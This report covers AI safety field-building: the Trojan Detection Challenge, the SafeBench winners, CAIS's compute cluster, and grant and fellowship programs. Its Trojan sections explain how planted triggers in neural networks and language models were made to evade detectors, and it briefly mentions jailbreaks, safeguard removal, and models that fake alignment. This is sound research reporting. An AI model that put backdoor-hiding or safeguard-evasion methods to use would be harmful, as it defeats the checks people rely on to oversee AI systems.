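Researchers at CAIS and several universities organized the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition held at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023. The task came almost directly from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, but American government researchers had already started a Trojan detection competition called TrojAI in 2019, and the best detectors already caught most ordinary Trojans. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that they wanted to know what would happen if somebody deliberately made the Trojans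 hard to detect.

For the 2022 competition, the organizers trained thousands of small neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, traffic signs or everyday objects. They planted Trojans in many of these networks, so that a particular patch or pattern in a picture would trigger a label they had chosen. To hide a Trojan, they started with a clean network and kept the altered version as similar to it as they could.

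In the main task, entrants received 1,000 networks labeled as clean or Trojaned, then had to classify unlabeled ones. In other tasks, they had to identify the label a Trojan produced, find the location and shape of its trigger, and plant Trojans that existing detectors would miss. In the final round, entrants had to detect Trojans the organizers had made using a leading method from the planting task.

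The table compares the winners with the best of the methods the organizers tested themselves. The detection score is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random Trojaned network above a random clean one, so guessing scores 50. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and actual triggers, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
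|---|---|---|---|
| Detect Trojans | Detection score | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Predict the Trojan's label | Accuracy (percent) | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap (percent) | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Plant Trojans that evade detectors | Detection score (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Final round: detect evasive Trojans | Detection score | 60.3 | 100 |

Mazeika and colleagues were surprised by how well the entrants did. Two of the three existing detectors did no better than chance on the evasive Trojans, but two teams then found a way to detect them perfectly. This is encouraging for defenders, because new detectors may catch Trojans that current ones miss.

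The winning methods are less encouraging for anyone worried about deceptive AI. A team from the company Exness won the main task by calculating simple statistics about the numbers in each layer of a network and training a simple model to tell clean networks from Trojaned ones. This requires many labeled examples of similar networks, which somebody checking a single advanced AI system for hidden intentions would not have. Larsen and Lifland's worry about the competition seems to have been largely right.

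Mazeika and colleagues reported that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. Open Philanthropy paid for the $50,000 in prizes. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition run with the European Space Agency, describes participation in the earlier one as very limited and gives a figure of at most 18 teams in the detection task. The lower figure may count only teams on the final leaderboard. Either way, far fewer people did serious work on the problem than registered.

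### Finding triggers in language models

In 2023 the organizers moved the competition to language models and added a red teaming track. Entrants in that track had to get a model to behave badly in specified ways after its developers had trained it not to, as NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) explains. Both tracks had a version with a smaller model so that people with less computing power could take part.

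CAIS counted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, nearly three times as many submissions as in 2022. The advertised prize money had fallen from $50,000 to $30,000, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), so the growth probably had more to do with growing interest in language models than with the prizes. The two competitions had different tasks, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

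The Trojan track was much harder than the main task of 2022. The organizers trained a language model to produce 100 specific texts, each in response to ten different triggers (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). For example, an innocent-looking phrase might make a model write a command that changes a computer's system settings. Entrants knew all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

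The organizers averaged two scores, each from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful text when it received an entrant's proposed trigger. The other, called recall, measured how closely the proposals matched the triggers that the organizers had really planted. For a text with a set *Y* of planted triggers and a set *X* of proposed ones, it was

Recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*),

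where the sum is over every planted trigger *y*, the maximum is over every proposal *x*, and BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. So each planted trigger counted according to its closest match among the proposals.

The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the harmful texts but 0.167 for recall. Maloyan and colleagues calculated that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words would match by chance. The winners could therefore make the model produce nearly any of the texts, but had learned almost nothing about which triggers the organizers had planted.

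This happened because a language model has many accidental triggers as well as the planted ones. Maloyan and colleagues tried several ways to isolate the planted triggers, and none succeeded. In the models from the competition's development phase, they easily found strings that worked better than the planted triggers. The organizers planted the triggers more firmly in the final models, but this helped only slightly.

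Late in the competition, one team found that starting a search from a known trigger made it much faster to find a trigger for an unrelated text, which suggests that planted triggers have something in common inside the model. But a real defender would have even less to work with than the entrants, because an attacker would not provide a list of harmful texts or any sample triggers. Maloyan and colleagues thought a competent attacker's Trojans might be impossible to find.

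Together, the competition's two years showed that entrants were extremely good at recognizing that a network had a Trojan when they had plenty of examples, but bad at finding what triggered it. Even in 2022, the best team's guesses about the trigger's location had an overlap of only 28 percent with the actual location. This was a useful warning for people who hoped that Trojans would be practice for finding deception, since knowing what triggers bad behavior would be particularly important with a deceptive system.

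Other researchers have continued to use the competition. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tested a new detector on the 2022 networks and others from TrojAI. The European Space Agency competition set a similar trigger-finding task for models that forecast time series, which no earlier Trojan competition had covered. The Trojan Detection Challenge has had a modest influence. TrojAI would have given researchers a common set of Trojaned networks without CAIS, but the challenge's organizers seem to have done more than TrojAI to popularize the search for triggers.

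### A benchmark competition that lost its funding

CAIS also wanted new benchmarks, because a good one can direct the work of many researchers who have no contact with its sponsor. In October 2022 it announced a competition in *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*. It promised at least $100,000 in total and up to $500,000, with individual prizes of $50,000 to $100,000. Entrants only had to write a short explanation of a benchmark and how to build it. The judges were to be Hendrycks and the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Collin Burns.

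One forum reader liked that the prizes might be large enough to get serious work from people outside effective altruism. But the money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, and FTX collapsed within weeks of the announcement. CAIS cancelled the competition. The competition's website went down, and readers had to ask on the forum whether they could still enter.

The Future Fund had also paid for ML Safety Scholars, which finished before the collapse. Competitions are especially vulnerable to losing a donor because entrants do the work before the organizers pay. A researcher who had started on a proposal would have had reason to be wary of the next large prize.

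The ML Safety Newsletter had advertised two other large competitions shortly before. One offered $625,000 for using AI to forecast world events, and the other $100,000 for models that could recognize when a moral question was ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists neither among its past projects, although it does include three much less prominent paper awards, given at a 2022 computer vision conference for research on attacks other than tiny changes to an image.

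### SafeBench

In March 2024, CAIS followed up with SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. This time it asked for benchmarks that could test AI systems, not just ideas for them. Entries were due in February 2025.

The benchmark competition received nearly 100 entries. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good could come from progress on it, and how easily researchers could evaluate the results. CAIS announced eight winners in April 2025 in its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

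| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking challenges |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents resist hostile instructions in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well different backdoor attacks work on language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
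| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks for text models also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a model's internals reveal that it is only pretending to be aligned |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory procedures |

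Cybench has the best record of use. Zhang, a Stanford law student, created it with computer science students and professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. *BountyBench* (2025) identifies it as the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark that the American and British AI safety institutes used to test models before release. Anthropic also used it to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* discusses Cybench and CVE-Bench as examples for people designing similar tests, and notes that the early agents tested on Cybench could not solve any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

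Both institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench before it won the prize, so the prize does not explain this success. AgentDojo was also well known by then. Its developers at Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich had presented it at NeurIPS in 2024, and acceptance there probably helps an academic career more than the prize does.

SafeBench probably did more to publicize good work, and to get its developers to describe it as safety research, than to create it. The competition opened before either benchmark's success, so the prospect of a prize could have encouraged some entrants. But $250,000 divided among nearly 100 entries works out to only about $2,500 each, which is a much better reason to spend an afternoon submitting an existing benchmark than to spend months building a new one.

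The winning benchmarks Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench all test abilities that could make a model more dangerous. Governments and developers need such tests, but a higher score is not an improvement in safety. Maximizing a model's score on Cybench, for example, would make it better at hacking.

### Why university laboratories lacked computing

Prizes and courses are of limited use to a researcher who cannot run the experiments. Language models run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it in the usual way requires about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which takes at least 14 such GPUs. The GPUs also have to exchange data very quickly, so a laboratory cannot just buy the same number of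 separate computers.

The Center for AI Safety argued that the expense and difficulty of running such models kept many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. Its cluster had 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and staff to help people use them. By comparison, Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* describes a shared cluster that opened in the fall of 2024 with 40 GPUs of a newer, faster type. The University of Chicago's computer science department had 158 GPUs in May 2026, according to its *AI Cluster*. Most were smaller GPUs, and together they had about 40 percent as much memory as the Center's cluster.

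Some universities are much better equipped. Harvard's Kempner Institute claims to have one of the world's largest academic AI clusters, and in 2026 it was offering Harvard professors as many as 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting that much computing would cost about $92,000. CAIS's cluster was probably most valuable to good researchers at universities without comparable resources.

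The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that the cluster was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. CAIS later listed 16 of the professors it supported, at universities including Columbia, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Nine were assistant professors, who were good people to support because they can't risk many failed experiments and they choose what their students work on.

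### What researchers did with the cluster

CAIS opened the cluster in February 2023. By that November, about 200 people were using it for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it and produced 109 papers, which together had more than 4,000 citations.

Much of the research is clearly relevant to safety. One group used the cluster to show that text that bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models could be generated automatically. Another removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with only a few hundred dollars of computing. A third built a lie detector for language models that asks unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A", is less closely connected to safety. It is a good discovery about language models, but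 researchers with no interest in safety might well have made it.

The totals include papers by CAIS's own researchers, and Hendrycks is a coauthor of several, so they overstate what outside academics produced with CAIS's help. The papers average about 37 citations each, but citations are usually concentrated in a few popular papers, and the one on bypassing GPT-4's safeguards probably accounts for a large share. A paper counts in full even if its researchers used the cluster for only one of several experiments.

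CAIS surveyed the cluster's users to learn what would have happened without it. Of the laboratories that responded, 70 percent said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it significantly accelerated their research.

That is weak evidence, even if every answer was honest. Laboratories chose whether to respond, and those that depended heavily on the cluster had more reason to do so. They also wanted to keep using it, which gave them a reason not to tell CAIS it was unnecessary. CAIS published the percentages without the number of responses, so the 70 percent could represent seven laboratories or fifty.

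A project that was impossible "in its current scope" might still have been possible with a smaller model or fewer experiments, and the result might have been nearly as useful. CAIS's survey results do not show what professors would have done without the cluster. If a professor would have studied a smaller safety problem, the cluster improved safety research but did not attract anybody to it. Its effect was much larger if the professor would have worked on something else entirely.

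A much better test would compare the laboratories that got access with similar ones that applied but were turned down. Because capacity was limited, CAIS probably rejected some good applicants, and their later papers are public. If they published just as much safety research, the cluster had little effect on how much of it was done. Still, there is a case for free computing apart from the survey, because many universities had too few GPUs, and an experiment that needs 64 cannot run on eight in a reasonable time.

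### Which programs were still running in 2026

The cluster was still operating in 2026. *Getting Started*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) user guide, was online in July of that year and told new users to have the professor in charge of their project contact CAIS. But by September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers who already had safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, so a professor who had never worked on safety could no longer use the free computing to start.

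In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety was promoting two courses, one based on the textbook and an introductory one with the online education company Coursera. It said the textbook course was training more than 1,000 people. It had also set up a three-month fellowship on AI's effects on society. The center was still publishing the ML Safety Newsletter, and a recent issue, *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, covered two new tests of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks.

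Most of the competitions had ended. CAIS was still listing SafeBench as active in December 2025, eight months after announcing the winners, so its project lists are not always up to date. The same list included Intro to ML Safety and a $2,000 scholarship for students who find a mentor for safety research, but not ML Safety Scholars. The technical ML safety course remained available online, but the newer courses mainly covered AI's risks and governance, and students could take them without learning to do machine learning research.

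## What did grants to university laboratories pay for and require?

Free computing lets a laboratory run larger experiments, but a professor still has to pay the students who design them. Machine learning professors raise much of that money themselves, so a funder that pays only for certain topics can influence what a whole laboratory works on.

### How outside money reaches a laboratory

A funder normally pays the university, which pays the students and the bills. Under a grant, the university agrees to spend the money on a particular project and report on it. A contract gives the funder more control, because the funder can specify the work and refuse to pay if it is not delivered. With a gift, the funder gives up most of its control, and the professor can usually spend the money on anything within a broad purpose.

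Universities also charge overhead, or indirect costs, for things like laboratory space and shared equipment. Statecraft, a publication on how government works, gives the example of a million-dollar research grant that brings the university another $500,000. Philanthropic funders generally pay much less. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of a project's direct costs, and OpenAI set the same limit for its safety grants. The limit is not specific to AI safety. Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* lists 10 percent as the foundation's usual rate for universities.

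Overhead is charged as a percentage of the money spent on research, so a total payment of a million dollars leaves about $667,000 for research at a rate of 50 percent, but $909,000 at 10 percent. The lower rate helps the professor, but the university has to cover the rest of its costs from other sources and may object. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said it might be able to send the money through a university's gift office if the university did not charge overhead on gifts.

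### From individual professors to open calls

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute ran the first sizable competition for safety grants. It gave about $7 million, most of it donated by Elon Musk, to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed to that round, and in 2016 it gave about $5.6 million directly to help start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2017, it committed about $1.3 million over four years to Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, and three of his graduate students.

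A funder can choose professors individually only if it already knows whom to choose. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals from anyone, inside or outside universities, for projects costing up to $1 million and lasting up to two years. It wanted work on measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest.

Open Philanthropy stated its motives much more directly than *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had about a month earlier. Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent particular failures in training, or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI systems would take control from humanity. Staff advised applicants to spend most of the two-to-five-page description on the research itself, but promised to examine the explanation critically. A professor could still write a persuasive explanation without believing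 it, but doing so required some familiarity with the argument.

The foundation awarded the grants in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally gave a total of $14.5 million, and Good Ventures' page of the same title gives an updated total of $16.6 million. The two lists together name 28 recipients, 23 of them at universities or similar institutions. If the lists are complete, the average per recipient was about $600,000. The recipients included David Blei at Columbia, Chelsea Finn at Stanford, and Dan Klein at Berkeley, who were already prominent in mainstream machine learning. Truthfulness and honesty had the most recipients, with eight in the updated list, while measuring and forecasting risks had two.

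Open Philanthropy also made grants between its calls for proposals. For example, it gave Princeton $100,000 for Jason Lee's research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Scalable Oversight Research*. This was one of three grants for this work.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much larger. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million on 21 research areas over five months, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. The areas included hidden backdoors, models that pretend to be aligned, and ways to constrain AI systems that might be working against their operators. The foundation starred its favorite areas and discouraged applications in a few others, such as entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence.

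Applicants first had to send in only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. It would pay for almost anything a laboratory needed, including salaries, computing, and access to commercial models. It also offered start-up packages to new professors and people still looking for faculty jobs. These packages may be especially effective at influencing a field, because a new professor has not yet committed a group of students to other topics. Huan Sun, an associate professor at Ohio State, won two of the grants, according to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities.

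### A government program with philanthropic money

Grants from a foundation devoted to AI risk could still make safety look like one donor's interest. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main source of public money for American computer science, offered more conventional recognition. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced a $20 million program in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. The Center for AI Safety said it had helped initiate and advise the fund, and a forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, said the announcement followed a year of negotiation.

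NSF planned about nine awards in each of two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American institutions could apply. Researchers on the larger projects had to test their methods on an actual system, and NSF would return without review any of their proposals that didn't include a plan for this.

The program's subject was close to CAIS's agenda. NSF asked for systems that withstand extreme events and for ways to monitor them for anomalous behavior, which covers much of what Hendrycks and colleagues had called robustness and monitoring. It also counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure, which is an alignment problem, though NSF didn't use the word "alignment." The program excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving standard performance, much as Hendrycks and Woodside's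 rule about capabilities externalities had recommended. A commenter on the forum announcement doubted that this exclusion covered research on how models work that would be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. The topic was already popular, and the rule stopped researchers from collecting safety grants for work they were doing anyway.

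The philanthropic partners had little control over individual awards. They could observe the review process and see anonymous reviews, but NSF chose the reviewers and made the decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. A professor who won one of these grants had therefore persuaded other scientists, which probably carries more weight in a university department than persuading a foundation's staff.

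NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth a total of $10.9 million. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A team at Virginia planned to test driving software in rare but realistic situations, and one at Princeton wanted to build a supervisor that could intervene before a robot did something unsafe. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, were clearly about systems that generate text or other content. Evidently, the scientific reviewers either had a broader idea of safety than the people worried about advanced AI or received few good proposals on those people's concerns.

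### Companies and the British government

In December 2023 OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The program offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million for research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe. OpenAI especially wanted to attract new people. One research topic was whether a weak supervisor, such as a human, can train a much stronger model to behave well. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations.

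Schmidt Sciences started a program on the science of AI safety and announced $10 million for 27 projects in February 2025. Developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. One set of its grants went to projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects included research at Illinois on the hacking abilities of AI agents and at Toronto on how groups of language models punish one another's behavior.

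Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, began with smaller grants. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. A later AISI fund for security research had the same maximum.

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, was much larger. Its funders eventually included governments, foundations, and the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million of a £27 million total. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals, and funded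 60 projects. Some of the money went outside universities, including to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio.

The program's projects were unusually short for academic research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* told applicants to expect them to last four to six months. The program would not pay for training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. These terms suit an experienced group with an experiment ready to run, but a professor could not use the grant to support a new doctoral student through a degree.

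The British government also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI later closed applications to *The Alignment Project* and said a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Such changes make it risky for a professor to organize a laboratory around one funder's interests.

NSF and the defense research agency DARPA were also planning a joint program, AI Forge, in 2026. According to Granted AI, it would offer universities roughly $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year on topics such as interpretability and control. Recipients would have to share intellectual property as open source, a stricter condition than the safety funders had generally set.

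### Whether grantees had to publish

Most of these funders considered publications in some way, but their terms did not make payment depend on conference acceptance. The table lists terms from the funders' calls and guidance and from the British government's standard contract.

| Program | Terms on publication | Reports to the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | No stated requirement | Three pages every six months, then a final report |
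| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | No stated requirement | No schedule in the call |
| NSF, 2023 | Papers must credit NSF and its partners | Annual and final reports, plus a public summary |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Grantees should publish or otherwise release their results | A brief email every quarter |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Applicants describe how they will share findings; publishing is an allowed expense | Monthly reports in the standard contract, then a final report |

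OpenAI stated the clearest expectation, but a grantee could meet it by putting a report on a website. NSF's rules for all its awards also expect researchers to submit significant findings for publication promptly. NSF grantees list their publications and other products of the project in annual reports, which NSF shares with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF can delay later funding for a researcher who fails to submit a required report, but this penalty does not apply to a lack of papers.

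Publication mattered more before the award than after it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to list up to five relevant papers, patents, preprints or products by themselves and their collaborators. Assessors considered the team's track record and its plans for sharing findings. This favors people who have already published, even if only as good preprints.

The British contract places several conditions on researchers but does not require a paper. Under the template from DSIT, the government department that contains AISI, the department pays monthly for work already done, subject to claims and reports. It can suspend payments or demand money back if it considers progress unsatisfactory. Researchers keep the rights to what they produce, but the government can use and publish it. Researchers must acknowledge the government's support when they write about the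 project. AISI warned that other funders in the coalition might use different agreements.

Funders probably did not need to formally require conference submissions, because professors and students already had strong career reasons to send good results to the main conferences. The same money would have been much less likely to produce conference papers at a nonprofit whose staff preferred to publish on forums, so funders influenced where safety research appeared by choosing university laboratories.

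### Two grants and the papers that followed

Open Philanthropy's grant to Liang at Stanford, which began in 2017, paid for people. Liang had also received money from the Future of Life Institute in its 2015 round. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Liang, credited both funders. ICLR accepted the paper for its main track in 2018.

The researchers wanted a guarantee that a classifier would resist attack, because earlier defenses had often failed when someone invented a stronger attack. They developed a way to calculate an upper limit on the damage any attacker could do, then trained a small network to minimize that limit. For handwritten digits, they proved that an attacker who changed each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could not make the network misclassify more than 35 percent of the test images. This was useful progress on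 a problem that machine learning academics already recognized, and reviewers could appreciate it without any interest in existential risk.

The other grant is a better test of what the money changed. David Bau at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion received support under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Their paper with Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2022 and acknowledged the foundation's alignment grant. They identified parts of a language model that were important for recalling a fact, then altered them so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In an ICLR 2023 paper, the group extended the method to thousands of facts at once.

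Proposals for the 2021 call were due on 10 January 2022, and Open Philanthropy did not expect to make final decisions until late March. The researchers had already posted a first version of the NeurIPS paper in February, so the grant cannot have prompted the work, though it may have helped them improve and extend it. Counting the papers that credit a funder overstates the funder's effect because the count will include cases like this one.

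Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. The grant probably had a greater effect than a reader would guess from the first paper's acknowledgment, because it let him plan further work and keep students working on the subject. But Bau had already been studying the insides of neural networks for years, and another funder might have paid for the research.

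### New research or new labels

The main argument for funding established professors is that each one can bring several students and a good reputation to a new subject. A professor with no safety money may have to assign students to topics that other sponsors will fund. A safety grant can let those students write their theses on safety, and some of them may later run their own laboratories.

A professor may describe existing research as safety research, receive a grant, and do almost the same work the laboratory would have done anyway. Applicants have reason to emphasize the connection to safety, and funders have reason to accept it because they want to report that respected academics have joined the field.

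The list of awards partly supports this objection. Several of the NSF projects would have fitted easily into older programs on robotics or control engineering. In one of the projects AISI chose to illustrate its portfolio, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that Silverstein had already developed with another researcher. They hope its predictable behavior will make models easier to steer toward safe outcomes. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying their field's existing tools for designing incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

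But both of those projects involve more than a new label. Somebody has to find out whether Silverstein's method works on modern AI systems and whether it helps make them safer, and economists who know how to design incentives are well suited to study AI systems that respond to them. Researchers often change fields by applying an old method to a new problem. The objection is strongest when the planned experiments would be the same without the safety motive. A funder can check this by asking what the applicant would do differently without that motive.

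More money for existing work can also be valuable. If a professor who already studies interpretability uses a grant to hire two more students, the field gets more interpretability research. The grant has no effect only if the professor would have done the same work with money from elsewhere.

Samuel Bowman is probably the best example of a grantee who clearly changed his research subject, not just how he described it. He was known for helping to create GLUE, a standard test of how well models understand language, and received money under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. He set up an alignment research group at New York University in 2022 and later led alignment research at Anthropic. But he was already writing in 2021 about the danger of understating what language models could do, so the grant may have helped him make a change he had already decided on.

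Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work. It gave no number and did not compare them with researchers it had turned down. Funders could make that comparison fairly easily. AISI, for example, has about 740 unsuccessful applications from its first round and could count how many of those applicants publish on alignment over the next few years. If most of them do, the grants mainly rewarded people who were already interested. The grants probably did redirect laboratories if the unsuccessful applicants return to their old subjects while the winners keep working on alignment.

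## What became of the doctoral students who were funded?

A fellowship pays a doctoral student's stipend and tuition directly, so the student does not have to study whatever a supervisor's grants pay for. The student still needs a supervisor willing to advise the research, but the supervisor does not need money to fund it.

Open Philanthropy awarded the Open Phil AI Fellowship to about 40 doctoral students from 2018 to 2022. The Future of Life Institute has selected 17 doctoral fellows for a program named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Five students held both fellowships, so the two programs have supported a little over 50 people.

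Open Philanthropy gave its AI fellows unusual freedom. According to the program's web page, *AI Fellowship*, they could take the money to another research group or university, postpone it during an internship, or change topics within AI. The foundation claimed no rights over their research and said it would do its best to keep supporting anyone who wanted to work outside a university.

The fellowship also carried some prestige. When Ruth Fong won one as a doctoral student, the University of Oxford publicized it in *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* and noted that she was one of just seven worldwide. Such an award could help a student whose department considers safety an odd subject. Open Philanthropy also hoped to create a peer group, and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year. It welcomed applicants who already had funding, and for them the peer group and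 the prestige were probably the main attractions.

### Five classes of Open Phil fellows

In the later rounds, fellows received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research expenses, and their tuition and fees. The table gives the size and cost of each class.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.135 million | $162,000 |
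| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.3 million | $260,000 |
| 2022 | Not given | 11 | $1.84 million | $167,000 |

The totals are estimates that Open Philanthropy made before it knew future tuition costs and exchange rates, and its records don't always match those of its partner, Good Ventures. For 2018, the table uses the figure from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, but Open Philanthropy gives $1.245 million for the same seven people, or about $178,000 each. For 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1 million for four fellows but then describes five, while Good Ventures gives $1.3 million for five. Perhaps the fifth fellow accepted late and only one of the foundations updated its total.

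The cost per fellow in 2022 looks low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 11 fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. If all 11 cost about the same, Open Philanthropy paid for the equivalent of 8.5 fellows, and the full cost of each was about $216,000.

Over the five years, the average was about $217,000 per fellow. Five years of the stipend and research money alone would come to $250,000, but support normally ended after the fifth year of the doctorate, and most fellows had already started their doctorates when they won the fellowship. The average laboratory grant under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call would have paid for nearly three fellows.

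Open Philanthropy accepted about 4 percent of applicants in 2018 and a little over 1 percent in 2021. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

### Most fellows were not safety researchers

The 2020 call, reproduced in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI". Applicants did not need a safety project, but they had to be interested in improving the outcome of transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy compared in importance to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

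When someone on a forum compared the fellows with safety-minded doctoral students elsewhere, Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, replied that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The other person answered that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, which seems right. For the early classes, Open Philanthropy was betting that excellent researchers who thought seriously about AI's long-term effects would eventually find useful things to do.

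Some of the fellows' research had very little to do with safety. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* for 2019 describes Aidan Gomez as looking for ways to scale neural networks toward trillions of parameters. Cody Coleman, who was in the 2020 class with Hendrycks, was working to reduce the cost of producing the best models, according to Open Philanthropy. Both projects would have counted as research to avoid under Hendrycks and Woodside's rule about capabilities externalities.

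The foundation gradually asked more of applicants. In October 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal 2021) invited students who wanted to focus on AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts". In the last version of the program page, the foundation asked for research that would make a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Applicants wrote two pages on their interests and how these related to such risks. Staff thought a student's reasoning could reveal more than the immediate research plan, which makes sense since students could change topics the following year.

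The fellows' research interests also changed. In Open Philanthropy's short published descriptions, 3 of the 30 fellows in the first four classes wanted to align AI with human values. In 2022, 6 of 11 wanted to align it with people's values, preferences or wishes. This count is crude because it omits related subjects such as robustness, and students may simply have started using a more fashionable word. The Future of Life Institute shared the cost of five fellows, including four of those six, so a stricter funder accounts for much of the change.

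Open Philanthropy has not named a class since 2022, and the fellowship is on pause until further notice.

### The Buterin fellowship and its pledge

The Future of Life Institute requires fellows to work from the start on AI existential safety, as narrowly defined in its selection criteria. Students already enrolled in a doctorate qualify only if they "would not otherwise have funding" for such research. Open Philanthropy had no such condition. The institute's rule should exclude some students who would do the same work anyway, although applicants have a reason to say they have no other funding.

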